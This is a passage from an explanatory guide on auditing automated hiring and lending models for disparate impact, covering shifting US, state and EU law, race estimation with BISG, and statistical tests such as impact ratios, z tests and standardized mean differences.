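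They also see a particular danger in automated hiring, and describe disparate impact law as "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated systems for unjustified barriers. Employers rarely intend a vendor's model to disadvantage a group, so a law that covered only intentional discrimination would seldom apply to such models.

In credit, the agencies have a stronger argument from the text, but the legislative history is against them. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law centre NCLC, notes that a 1970s Senate report documents Congress's intention to apply the employment doctrine to credit. Federal agencies accepted that reading for about 50 years, and in 2018 the Office of Legal Counsel told the CFPB that it was reasonable. The Office now says it was answering a different question, because courts then deferred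 to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in 2024, so judges need not accept the CFPB's new interpretation either.

Courts will have to settle whether ECOA covers disparate impact, which the Supreme Court has never decided. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued on 27 May to have the rule set aside, arguing that it dismantles fundamental protections in the statute (NFHA, 2026). The question has also reached a federal appeals court in *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union*, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief supporting the CFPB's reading.

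### What applicants can still enforce

American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* points out that neither a federal agency nor the president can repeal a law passed by Congress. A rejected job applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before suing, but can sue even if the agency does nothing with it. The larger difficulty is that applicants seldom know that software rejected them and do not have the other applicants' results, so they lose a great deal when the agency stops investigating.

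An employer that relies on the June opinion takes a risk, because Title VII protects employers that follow a written interpretation by the EEOC in good faith, and the Justice Department wrote this opinion. ECOA has a similar defence for lenders that follow the CFPB's official rules, and it can apply even if a court later strikes down the rule. A lender that stops testing for disparities may therefore have some protection under ECOA, but not under housing law or state law.

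Mortgage lending is still subject to disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities*. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) advises housing providers to keep assessing their policies even if the housing department withdraws its regulations. The Act also covers home equity and home improvement loans. It does not cover most car loans, credit cards or personal loans, so federal liability for unintended disparities in those products is now much less certain.

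Separate employment laws cover age and disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the employer can justify them. The Supreme Court has recognised disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but employers can defend a practice by showing that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants cannot bring these age claims, though existing employees can.

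### State laws

State officials have become the main public enforcers. Twenty-one state attorneys general opposed the CFPB's rule before it became final. On the day the CFPB published it, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may still be unlawful in that state. Massachusetts had already brought such a case against the student lender Earnest.

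In September 2026, 14 state attorneys general issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They represent Massachusetts, Maryland, New York, California, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon, Vermont and Washington. They call disparate impact liability constitutional and say they will keep enforcing it. NFHA (2026) dates the guidance to 17 September and notes that it covers fields including lending, employment and healthcare. The guidance creates no new duties, but the attorneys general use it to tell companies in their states not to take the federal position as permission.

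Since 1 October 2025, regulations under California's employment discrimination law have covered automated systems that screen, rank or recommend job applicants, and employers must keep the related data for four years. A court or agency can consider whether an employer tested a system for bias, how good and how recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that cannot retrain its model could therefore cite a careful audit in its defence, though the audit would help much less if the employer ignored the results.

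New Jersey did not sign the 14-state guidance, but its civil rights agency adopted regulations in December 2025 that explain how disparate impact works under state law in employment, housing, credit and other fields. The regulations also address automated decision tools. In Illinois, an amendment in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group.

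Colorado's AI law has been less stable. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unequal effects, in decisions such as hiring and lending. Only the state attorney general could enforce it. Legislators postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 and then considered replacing it with a narrower law. A federal executive order of December 2025 had criticised the Act and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Colorado's general anti-discrimination law applies to employers regardless of what happens to the AI Act.

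### New York City's audit requirement

New York City requires an audit but sets no limit on disparity. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish the impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, and must notify candidates. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although that figure could help plaintiffs suing under Title VII.

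For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that is ignoring the law.

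The city's enforcement has done little to fill that gap. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people working in or around this system for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that the law does not clearly define which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor. Vendors and employers therefore decided much of this themselves. Auditors also struggled to get the data they needed. A legal duty to publish results does not solve that problem when a vendor holds the records.

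### Healthcare

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most US hospitals. Since May 2025, a 2024 regulation has required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify patient care decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce each tool's risk of discrimination.

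A hospital that met that duty by looking only for inputs such as race could still miss serious problems. It would not have found the health algorithm that used past spending to measure illness, because race was not an input. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the hospital's use of the algorithm, but patients would struggle to sue over an unintended racial disparity. Section 1557 applies Title VI's rules on race, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private plaintiffs cannot sue under Title VI for disparate impact. Courts have disagreed about how far that limit applies to Section 1557.

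### The European Union

The EU AI Act classes systems for recruitment and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Developers must examine their data for possible biases and take measures against them, though the Act sets no maximum disparity. Organisations that use the systems must monitor them and assign people to oversee them, and lenders must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use.

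As originally passed, the Act applied these duties to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An employer or lender can rely on the later date only if the amendment is in force.

The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market when these duties began, until someone significantly changes their design. A fixed model may therefore remain exempt, but retraining it to reduce a disparity could bring it under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.

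Older EU equality laws apply in the meantime. They forbid indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. In employment, the protected grounds include race, sex, age and disability. For services such as credit, EU law covers race and sex, and some countries add further grounds. People can sue in national courts, where an organisation must show that a practice with unequal effects is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

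### When the vendor is liable

US employment law has traditionally held the employer responsible for a selection tool, even if a vendor built it. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, tests whether applicants can also sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and employers rejected him every time. He argues that Workday's screening tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability.

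Title VII's definition of an employer includes an employer's agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed disparate impact claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that employers had delegated part of their hiring to it by letting its software recommend some candidates and reject others. She dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. A vendor whose software only stored or sorted applications as an employer instructed would be harder to sue on this theory.

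In May 2025, the judge let the age claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 2020. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025, she extended the group to people whose applications went through HiredScore, a screening product Workday had acquired. In these preliminary rulings, she did not find that the software discriminates.

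If courts uphold the agent theory, hiring-model vendors will have more reason to test and repair their models, since one faulty model could expose them to claims from applicants to many employers. Credit-model vendors face less pressure because fair lending rules generally do not cover them.

### Whether an audit creates evidence

An organisation's audit can help people who sue it, because plaintiffs can usually demand relevant documents during a lawsuit. A report that a vendor's score produces an impact ratio of 0.6 would supply much of the evidence needed for the first step of the test, and a list of rejected alternatives could help with the last. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported that the June opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintended bias.

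Companies often have lawyers commission an audit so that they can claim legal privilege. US courts generally protect communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying scores and decisions, which a plaintiff's expert could analyse. Regulation B has a separate privilege for lenders that test themselves and correct likely violations. It applies only to tests that generate new information, such as sending mystery applicants to a branch, so a statistical analysis of existing loan files does not qualify.

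A decision-maker can know about a disparity without intending it. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts hiring preference for veterans, although legislators knew it would mostly benefit men. The Court asked whether they had adopted the preference because of its effect on women or merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case, but it suggests that an audit alone would not prove disparate treatment.

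An organisation that acts on an audit also risks a claim of intentional discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Title VII separately bans adjusting test scores by race or sex. A rejected applicant could use the audit report to show why the employer made a change.

An organisation that avoids an audit still faces these risks, because its records contain the decisions that produced a disparity. An employer that has never tested its model will also find it harder to show business necessity, and under California's rules the lack of testing can count against it. The case for auditing is strongest for hiring and mortgages, where disparate impact liability still clearly applies, and in states that enforce their own laws.

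| Domain | Law | Who can sue or enforce | Does unintended disparity count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hiring: race, sex, religion, national origin | Title VII | Applicants, employees and the EEOC, which has stopped pursuing disparate impact | Yes, unless justified |
| US hiring: disability | Americans with Disabilities Act | Applicants, employees and the EEOC | Yes, unless justified |
| US hiring: age | Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Applicants, employees and the EEOC | Yes for employees; courts disagree about applicants |
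| US mortgages and other home loans | Fair Housing Act | Borrowers, the housing department and the Justice Department | Yes, under Supreme Court precedent |
| Other US credit | ECOA | Applicants, the CFPB, the FTC and bank regulators | Federal agencies say no; the Supreme Court has not decided |
| Hiring and credit in many states | State civil rights and lending laws | State officials and often individuals | Yes in many states, including California, New Jersey and New York |
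| Hiring in New York City | Local Law 144 | Mainly the city | No, but employers must audit and publish |
| US healthcare | Section 1557 | Patients and the federal health department | Disputed for private claims about race; providers must try to reduce risks from certain tools |
| EU hiring and credit | AI Act | National authorities | No set limit, but developers must check for bias |
| EU hiring and credit | Equality laws | Individuals and, in some countries, equality bodies | Yes, unless justified; the grounds covered vary |

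## Collecting decisions and demographic data for the audit

An auditor needs to know what the organisation decided about each applicant and which demographic group each applicant belongs to. The decisions are usually in the organisation's own systems, but many organisations have never held the demographic data.

### Records from the live system

| Record | Why the auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Score at the time of the decision | A score recalculated later may reflect newer information about the applicant |
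| Cutoff in force that day | Shows whom the cutoff itself turned away |
| Final decision | Gives the selection rates |
| Human override and its reason | Separates the effect of staff from the effect of the model |
| Model version | Prevents the auditor from mixing two models |
| Dates of application and decision | Match each case to a version and a cutoff |
| Later outcome | Needed for equal opportunity, equalized odds and calibration |

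A bank's validation team may already have most of these records. Hurlin and colleagues note that fairness checks on credit models typically take place during backtesting, when validators compare a model's predictions with actual outcomes.

Lenders and employers might delete records that an audit needs. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, and federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year. A lender that counts defaults over two years would have about a month to match outcomes to applications before it could delete the files.

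If a vendor exposes only scores, the customer can still join them to its own decisions and outcomes, then compare selection rates at any cutoff and check calibration among the people it approved. If the scores come in coarse bands, such as 0 to 5, the auditor can test only cutoffs between bands. The worst case is a vendor that passes on a shortlist and withholds the other applicants' scores, because the auditor cannot calculate selection rates without knowing who was turned away.

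Customers also may not know when a vendor changes its model. To check, they can store a few hundred applications and resubmit them every month, if the contract allows it. If identical applications get different scores, something has changed.

### Which decisions to count

A job applicant may face a knockout question, a score, a recruiter and an interview. Title VII plaintiffs normally have to identify the practice that caused a disparity, so it makes sense to measure each stage separately as well as the whole process.

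An audit that covers only the applicants the model scored can miss a gap that arises earlier. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an application that includes a long online assessment. Ninety men and 60 women finish it, and the model passes half of each group. The impact ratio among scored applicants is 1.0. Among everyone who started, 45 men and 30 women passed, for a ratio of 0.67. The employer can detect this gap only if it logs unfinished applications and asks about sex near the start of the form.

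A time window that spans a change in the approval cutoff can also distort the comparison between groups. Suppose a lender approves 30% of both groups in January, then lowers its cutoff and approves 70% of both in February. Group A submits 100 applications in January and 300 in February, while group B submits 300 and then 100. Over the two months, the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, although their approval rates were equal in each month. Auditors often want a long window because small groups produce few cases, but they should calculate the rates separately for each cutoff and model version before combining them.

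### Why race is often missing

ECOA and Regulation B generally forbid US lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, since the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires lenders to collect and report race, ethnicity and sex. In 2010 Congress ordered similar reporting for small-business loans, but the CFPB has repeatedly postponed it.

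Regulation B lets a lender ask applicants for demographic data, such as race, to test its own compliance. Chen, Kallus and colleagues note in *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) that answering must be voluntary and must not affect the decision. Lenders that keep race data away from their modellers may be reluctant to ask.

Employers can ask applicants for their race and sex, and many US employers do so on a separate form. Applicants can decline to answer, and even a modest number of blanks can make the result uncertain. Suppose 500 applicants say they are white and 250 of them advance, while 200 say they are Black and 80 advance. The Black selection rate is then 0.8 times the white rate. Another 100 applicants, all of them either white or Black, leave the question blank, and 40 of them advance. Depending on their race, the ratio for all 800 applicants could range from 0.57 to 1.12.

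*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) attributes missing demographic data in healthcare to the cost of collection and patients' fear of discrimination.

### Estimating race from surname and address

US auditors commonly fill the gap with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed and the CFPB adopted for examining lenders. It gives each person a probability of belonging to each of six racial and ethnic groups. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) sets out the procedure:

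1. Clean the surname and look it up in a census list that gives the racial make-up of everyone with that name.
2. Convert the address to a census block group, a small area, or to a ZIP code if the address is imprecise.
3. For each racial group, calculate the share of its US adult population that lives in that area.
4. Combine the surname and area figures with Bayes' theorem.

For race r, surname s and area g, the last step is:

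P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

In the census list that the CFPB used, 73% of people named Smith are non-Hispanic white. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat the other 27% as Black and assume the country has 150 million white adults and 30 million Black adults. If an applicant named Smith lives in an area with 200 white and 800 Black adults, that area contains 1.33 of every million white adults and 26.7 of every million Black adults. Multiplying by the surname probabilities gives 0.73 × 1.33 = 0.97 for white and 0.27 × 26.7 = 7.2 for Black. The probability that this applicant is Black is 7.2/(0.97 + 7.2), or 88%.

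The surname Smith raises the probability that a person is Black slightly above the area's own 80%, even though most Smiths are white, because Black adults in this example are 27% of Smiths but only 17% of the population.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. This assumption fails when relatives share a surname and live near each other. A later version of the method adds first names and needs a similar assumption about them.

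The CFPB tested BISG on mortgage applicants whose race it knew. It had to drop 12% of about 217,000 applications, nearly all because the applicant's name was not on the surname list. Among the rest, when a Black applicant was paired at random with an applicant of another race, BISG gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The estimates were close to useless for American Indian and multiracial applicants. According to the CFPB's *proxy methodology* page, its examiners switched in April 2024 to 2020 census data for neighbourhoods.

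### How estimated race distorts a gap

A method can rank people well by probability and still give the wrong disparity. Much depends on how the auditor uses the probabilities.

Some auditors assign people to a group once their estimated probability of belonging to it passes a set level. In a test, the CFPB labelled applicants Hispanic if their probability was 80% or above. This gave 8,314 Hispanic applicants, 1,084 of whom were not Hispanic, while 11,073 applicants had reported being Hispanic.

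Such labels can exaggerate a gap, as Chen and colleagues show with two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and the lender approves them all. The poorer one has 30 from group A and 70 from group B, and the lender rejects them all. The true approval rates are 70% for group A and 30% for group B, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who labels everyone with their neighbourhood's majority group would find rates of 100% and 0%.

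Probability weights give the correct approval rates in this case. The auditor counts each person in the richer neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group A and 0.3 of a member of group B, reverses the weights in the poorer one, and finds rates of 70% for group A and 30% for group B. These estimates are correct because the lender treats neighbours alike. Suppose instead that it approves 80% of group A and 60% of group B in the richer neighbourhood, and 40% and 20% in the poorer one.

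| Method | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 68% | 32% | 36 points |
| Majority label | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| Probability weights | 59.6% | 40.4% | 19.2 points |

The labels now overstate the gap and the weights understate it by almost half. Chen and colleagues derive the error that remains in a group's weighted approval rate, however large the sample:

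error = −E[Cov(member of the group, approved | Z)] / P(member of the group)

Z is the information the auditor used to estimate race, here the neighbourhood. The covariance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 in both neighbourhoods. Dividing by group A's 50% share of the population gives an error of −8.4 points, which accounts for the fall from 68% to 59.6%. Weighting therefore does not capture differences in treatment between people with the same surname and address data. The weights would be accurate if Z included every input to an automated decision, but census tables do not link race to credit histories.

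Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage records from 2011 and 2012, using location alone to estimate race. Assigning applicants a single race label overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while weighting applicants by their race probabilities understated them. Requiring a higher probability before assigning a label increased the overstatement. When the required probability was 90%, 63% of applicants got no label.

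More recent tests show that labelling people with their most probable race can exaggerate some gaps and understate others. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) used data on 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race. They assigned each voter the average car insurance premium quoted for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code, then labelled each voter with the most probable race. About a third of Black voters were labelled white. The gap between Black and white premiums was $2.66 a month with reported race and $3.42 with estimated race, but the Asian and Hispanic gaps were smaller with estimated race.

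Mixing people from different groups under one label would by itself have cut the gap for Black people to $1.71. But the labelling errors also varied with local racial make-up and income, which were related to premiums, and this widened the gap by more than the mixing narrowed it.

*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) tested labels and weights on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area, with known race and simulated surnames. Both understated the gap in approval rates. Black applicants' true approval rate was 0.87 times the white rate, and weights typically missed that ratio by about 0.11, nearly enough to make the gap disappear. The error arose partly because the standard method started from the racial mix of the local population, which was 45% Hispanic, while only 17% of the applicants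 were.

Fisher and colleagues, at the software company Stratyfy, recommend using a regression to find the group approval rates that best fit the race probabilities. With a starting mix adjusted for income, the regression cut the typical error to about 0.02. However, they had generated the surnames so that a name carried no information about approval beyond race, which favours their method. The regression fails badly if neighbourhood affects approval directly. For the two neighbourhoods in the table, it would give approval rates of 110% for group A and −10% for group B.

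They also cite a study of small-business loans by Greenwald and colleagues, which found an approval gap of 1.4 points when race was estimated with weighted BISG and 2.3 points when it was estimated from photographs. A better estimate of race should reduce such errors. *STRATA* (2025) proposes a different way to combine names and places, and reports that this method misclassifies fewer non-white people as white than BISG does.

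An auditor who finds an impact ratio of 0.83 using estimated race cannot assume that the true ratio is above 0.8, or even know whether 0.83 is too high or too low. A lender that also makes mortgages can at least test its method of estimating race on mortgage applicants, because it has their reported race.

### Reporting a range

Kallus and colleagues ask what the data can establish without assumptions about how race and approval are related. In the richer neighbourhood of the last example, the auditor knows that 74 of 100 people got loans and that 70 belong to group A. Only 30 people belong to group B, so the lender must have approved at least 44 members of group A and could have approved all 70. In the poorer neighbourhood, where the lender approved 26 people, anywhere from 0 to 26 of them could belong to group A.

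Across both neighbourhoods, the lender approved between 44 and 96 of group A's 100 members. It made 100 loans in total, so group B received between 4 and 56. The gap in approval rates could be anywhere from 12 points in group B's favour to 92 points in group A's. To narrow this range, the auditor would need a better predictor of race or of approval, or a further assumption that someone is willing to defend. Adding more applicants would not narrow it.

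Ranges calculated from real data can be just as unhelpful. Kallus and colleagues calculated the range of possible racial gaps for 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both to estimate race. Every range included both the true gap and zero, so none could establish that a gap existed. Their results were more informative for an algorithm that doses warfarin, a blood thinner. Genetic markers predict both race and the right dose, and the range calculated from them showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the algorithm was less likely to identify those who were Asian.

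A wide range of estimates is awkward to present to a board or a regulator, but it shows uncertainty that a single figure would hide. The CFPB's use of BISG contributed to a $98 million settlement with the car lender Ally in 2013, and critics have disputed the method ever since. An auditor could report the range alongside a point estimate and state the assumption the estimate depends on.

### Asking people, or asking someone else to hold the answers

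An organisation could replace guesses about race with people's own answers by surveying a random sample of past applicants, including those it rejected. It could put more effort into reaching each person in a sample than if it surveyed everyone. Rejected applicants have less reason to reply, so the organisation needs to check response rates separately for accepted and rejected applicants. Lenders would have to design the survey to fit Regulation B's exception for self-tests.

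Companies also sell demographic data. *Assessing Disparate Impact for Machine Learning Credit Scoring Models* (2021) compared such data with BISG for about half of the US credit population to see whether either was a reliable baseline. It concluded, in the words of its subtitle, that "The Available Data Do Not Meet Analytical Requirements".

A trusted third party can hold applicants' demographic answers when applicants do not want the decision-maker to see them. The lender sends it application numbers, scores and decisions, and receives only totals for each group, so staff who set cutoffs never see anyone's race. The third party must suppress small totals, since a report that the lender rejected all three Korean applicants at one branch would identify them. Data will still be missing for applicants who refuse to answer.

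### Legal limits on holding the data

US law mainly regulates how organisations obtain and use demographic data. A lender may estimate race to test for disparities but may not use the estimate to decide an application. New York City's guidance on Local Law 144 bars auditors from using inferred race or sex in the required hiring audits. Auditors must instead report how many applicants they left out because their race or sex was unknown.

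EU data protection law is stricter about holding demographic data. Race, ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, which an organisation may process only under listed exceptions such as explicit consent. Employers cannot easily rely on consent, because job applicants may feel unable to refuse. The EU's highest court has held that information that indirectly reveals a special category can also count, so estimates of ethnicity based on surnames may not avoid the rule. Sex and age are not special categories, so auditors can study them more freely.

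Article 10(5) of the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The ban on sharing is hard to reconcile with using a trusted third party.

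As originally passed, the allowance in Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act covers only providers, usually the developers. A bank that licenses a fixed credit model is normally a "deployer" under the Act, so it could not rely on the allowance to audit its own decisions by ethnicity. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the allowance to deployers. UK law already has a broader exception that lets organisations process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity or treatment, subject to safeguards.

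## Calculating and testing the disparity

An auditor who knows each applicant's group and the decision they received can calculate the disparity with little more than division. It is harder to judge whether the disparity is large and whether chance could have produced it.

### A lender with 12,000 applicants

Suppose a lender uses a vendor's fixed model that gives every applicant one of five scores. Each score is a probability of repayment and is accurate in both groups. The lender approves everyone who scores 0.90 or more.

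| Score | Group A applicants | Of whom would repay | Group B applicants | Of whom would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 2,850 | 300 | 285 | Approve |
| 0.90 | 2,500 | 2,250 | 400 | 360 | Approve |
| 0.85 | 1,500 | 1,275 | 400 | 340 | Decline |
| 0.75 | 1,500 | 1,125 | 400 | 300 | Decline |
| 0.55 | 1,500 | 825 | 500 | 275 | Decline |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,325 | 2,000 | 1,560 | |

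The lender approves 5,500 applicants from group A (55%) and 700 from group B (35%). Dividing 35% by 55% gives an impact ratio of 0.64, well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. At group A's approval rate, the lender would have approved another 400 people from group B.

The 20-point gap is worth reporting alongside the ratio, because the ratio depends heavily on the overall acceptance rate. An employer that hires 3% of one group and 2% of another has a ratio of 0.67, although the rates are only one point apart. A lender that approves 99% of one group and 90% of another has a ratio of 0.91, although it rejects the second group at ten times the rate. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) recommends measures based on differences for similar reasons. US auditors still need the ratio because the four-fifths rule uses it.

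The ratio can also improve while fewer people benefit, as the consultancy Charles River Associates notes in *What Is disparate impact testing?* (2023). If a stricter model approved 40% of group A and 30% of group B, the ratio would rise to 0.75, but 100 fewer people from group B would get loans.

Selection rates count all applicants, including those who would default. Among applicants who would repay, the lender approves 5,100 of 8,325 in group A (61%) and 645 of 1,560 in group B (41%). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) calls the gap between such rates the equal opportunity difference, which is 20 percentage points here. A real lender would have to estimate these figures because it can't observe whether declined applicants would have repaid.

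Neither gap proves that the lender treated anyone unfairly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) point out that low approval rates may simply reflect differences in creditworthiness. In this example, a single cutoff on an accurate score produced both gaps.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Even if a lender treated two groups identically, their approval rates would rarely match exactly. The two-sample z test compares the observed gap with the gaps that chance would typically produce:

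z = (s_A − s_B) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here s_A and s_B are the selection rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, 6,200/12,000 or 0.517. The denominator is 0.0122, so chance would typically produce a gap of about 1.2 points. The actual gap of 20 points is about 16.3 times as large, and this ratio is z. Auditors usually call a result statistically significant when z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap at least 1.96 times the denominator, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

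A large z does not mean a large disparity, because z also grows with the number of applicants.

| Applicants (A and B) | Approved (A and B) | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 55% and 35% | 0.64 | 16.3 |
| 100 and 20 | 55% and 35% | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 55% and 52% | 0.95 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 and 200,000 | 55% and 54.5% | 0.99 | 4.1 |

With 120 applicants, the same 20-point gap is not statistically significant. Two more approvals in group B would lift the impact ratio from 0.64 to 0.82, so the lender could pass the four-fifths rule by luck. A 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably consistent with the data, runs from 0.34 to 1.19 for the small lender and from 0.60 to 0.68 for the large one. The small lender has too few applicants to show whether it treats the groups alike.

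Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates how many members of a small group a model must reject before the result becomes significant. The lender in the example declines 48% of all applicants. If it declined everyone in a group of four, the result would still not be significant, because four applicants picked at random would all be declined about 5.5% of the time.

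An auditor can work out in advance how many applicants a test needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between selection rates of 55% and 35%, a standard formula gives about 93 applicants in each group. Detecting a gap between 55% and 52% takes about 4,300 in each. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes using the required sample size as a measure of bias, on the principle that smaller gaps take more cases to detect.

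When a vendor offers only a sample of its records, the auditor's estimates are less precise. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of what data auditors need, found that when the sample was cut by 70%, only 68% of the estimates fell inside the confidence interval from the full data.

### When a real gap is too small to matter

With thousands of applicants, almost any gap is statistically significant. For the lender with 12,000 applicants, a gap of about 2.4 points would be. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) relies on the impact ratio for this reason. Auditors therefore also ask whether a gap is practically significant, meaning large enough to matter. The best-known threshold for this is the four-fifths rule.

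Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) describes a split among courts over whether plaintiffs must prove practical significance. The federal appeals court in Boston held that they need not, while the one in New York rejected a claim because the disparity, though statistically significant, was small. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.95 and a z of 2.5 could therefore face a stronger claim in the Boston court than in the New York one.

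Many lenders use a stricter limit of 0.90 in their own reviews. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, considers this sensible for automated credit models because lenders can alter and test them more easily than most hiring procedures. The firm also supports having some limit because a lender that refused to worsen any disparity, however small, would have to reject a change that raised the impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowered the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98.

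*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*, a 2026 Daily Report article by lawyers, predicts that statistical evidence will remain central to employment lawsuits even if the EEOC repeals the guidelines. An employer that dropped the significance test and used only the four-fifths rule would be poorly prepared for those lawsuits.

Results close to a limit can also change with the numerical settings used to run the model. In *Same Model, Different People* (2026), one set of changes to these settings reversed 6 of the 17 pass-fail fairness verdicts whose confidence interval included the limit, and none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. An auditor who finds a ratio of 0.81 should report the interval and avoid calling the result a clear pass.

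### Comparing scores instead of decisions

Lenders often want to compare groups before anyone has chosen a cutoff, or when the score sets an interest rate. The impact ratio needs a yes-or-no decision, so they use the standardized mean difference:

SMD = (average score in group A − average score in group B) / standard deviation of all scores

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely applicants' scores are spread. Dividing by the standard deviation lets the lender compare models that use different scales. In the example, the average scores are 0.8325 and 0.78, and the standard deviation is 0.139, so the SMD is 0.38. Some practitioners look more closely at a model when the SMD exceeds 0.30, although CRA notes that financial regulators have set no limit.

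The SMD compares the groups' average scores, while approvals depend on how many people in each group score above the cutoff. Suppose two groups have bell-shaped score distributions whose means differ by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is below the 0.30 limit. A cutoff that passes 90% of the higher-scoring group passes 85% of the other, for an impact ratio of 0.94. If the cutoff passes only the top 10% of the higher-scoring group, it passes about 6% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.63. An employer that selects only a small share of applicants can therefore fail the four-fifths rule even when the SMD is within the limit.

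Before setting a cutoff, auditors can plot the impact ratio at every possible cutoff, as CRA recommends. The example lender's ratio would be 0.50 at a cutoff of 0.95 and 0.79 at a cutoff of 0.85.

The two measures gave conflicting results in an audit of Upstart, an online lending platform. Relman Colfax examined Upstart's model as an independent monitor under an agreement between the company and two advocacy groups. The model predicted each applicant's risk of default, and Upstart converted the prediction into an interest rate. Upstart declined applicants whose rate exceeded every eligible lender's maximum.

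For applicants in the first quarter of 2021, the SMDs for predicted risk and for interest rates were below 0.30 for every group tested. But the approval ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, and the difference was statistically significant. An audit of the scores alone would not have flagged this disparity. The monitor estimated race with BISG probability weights, so the ratio is subject to that method's uncertainty.

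### What four million job applications showed

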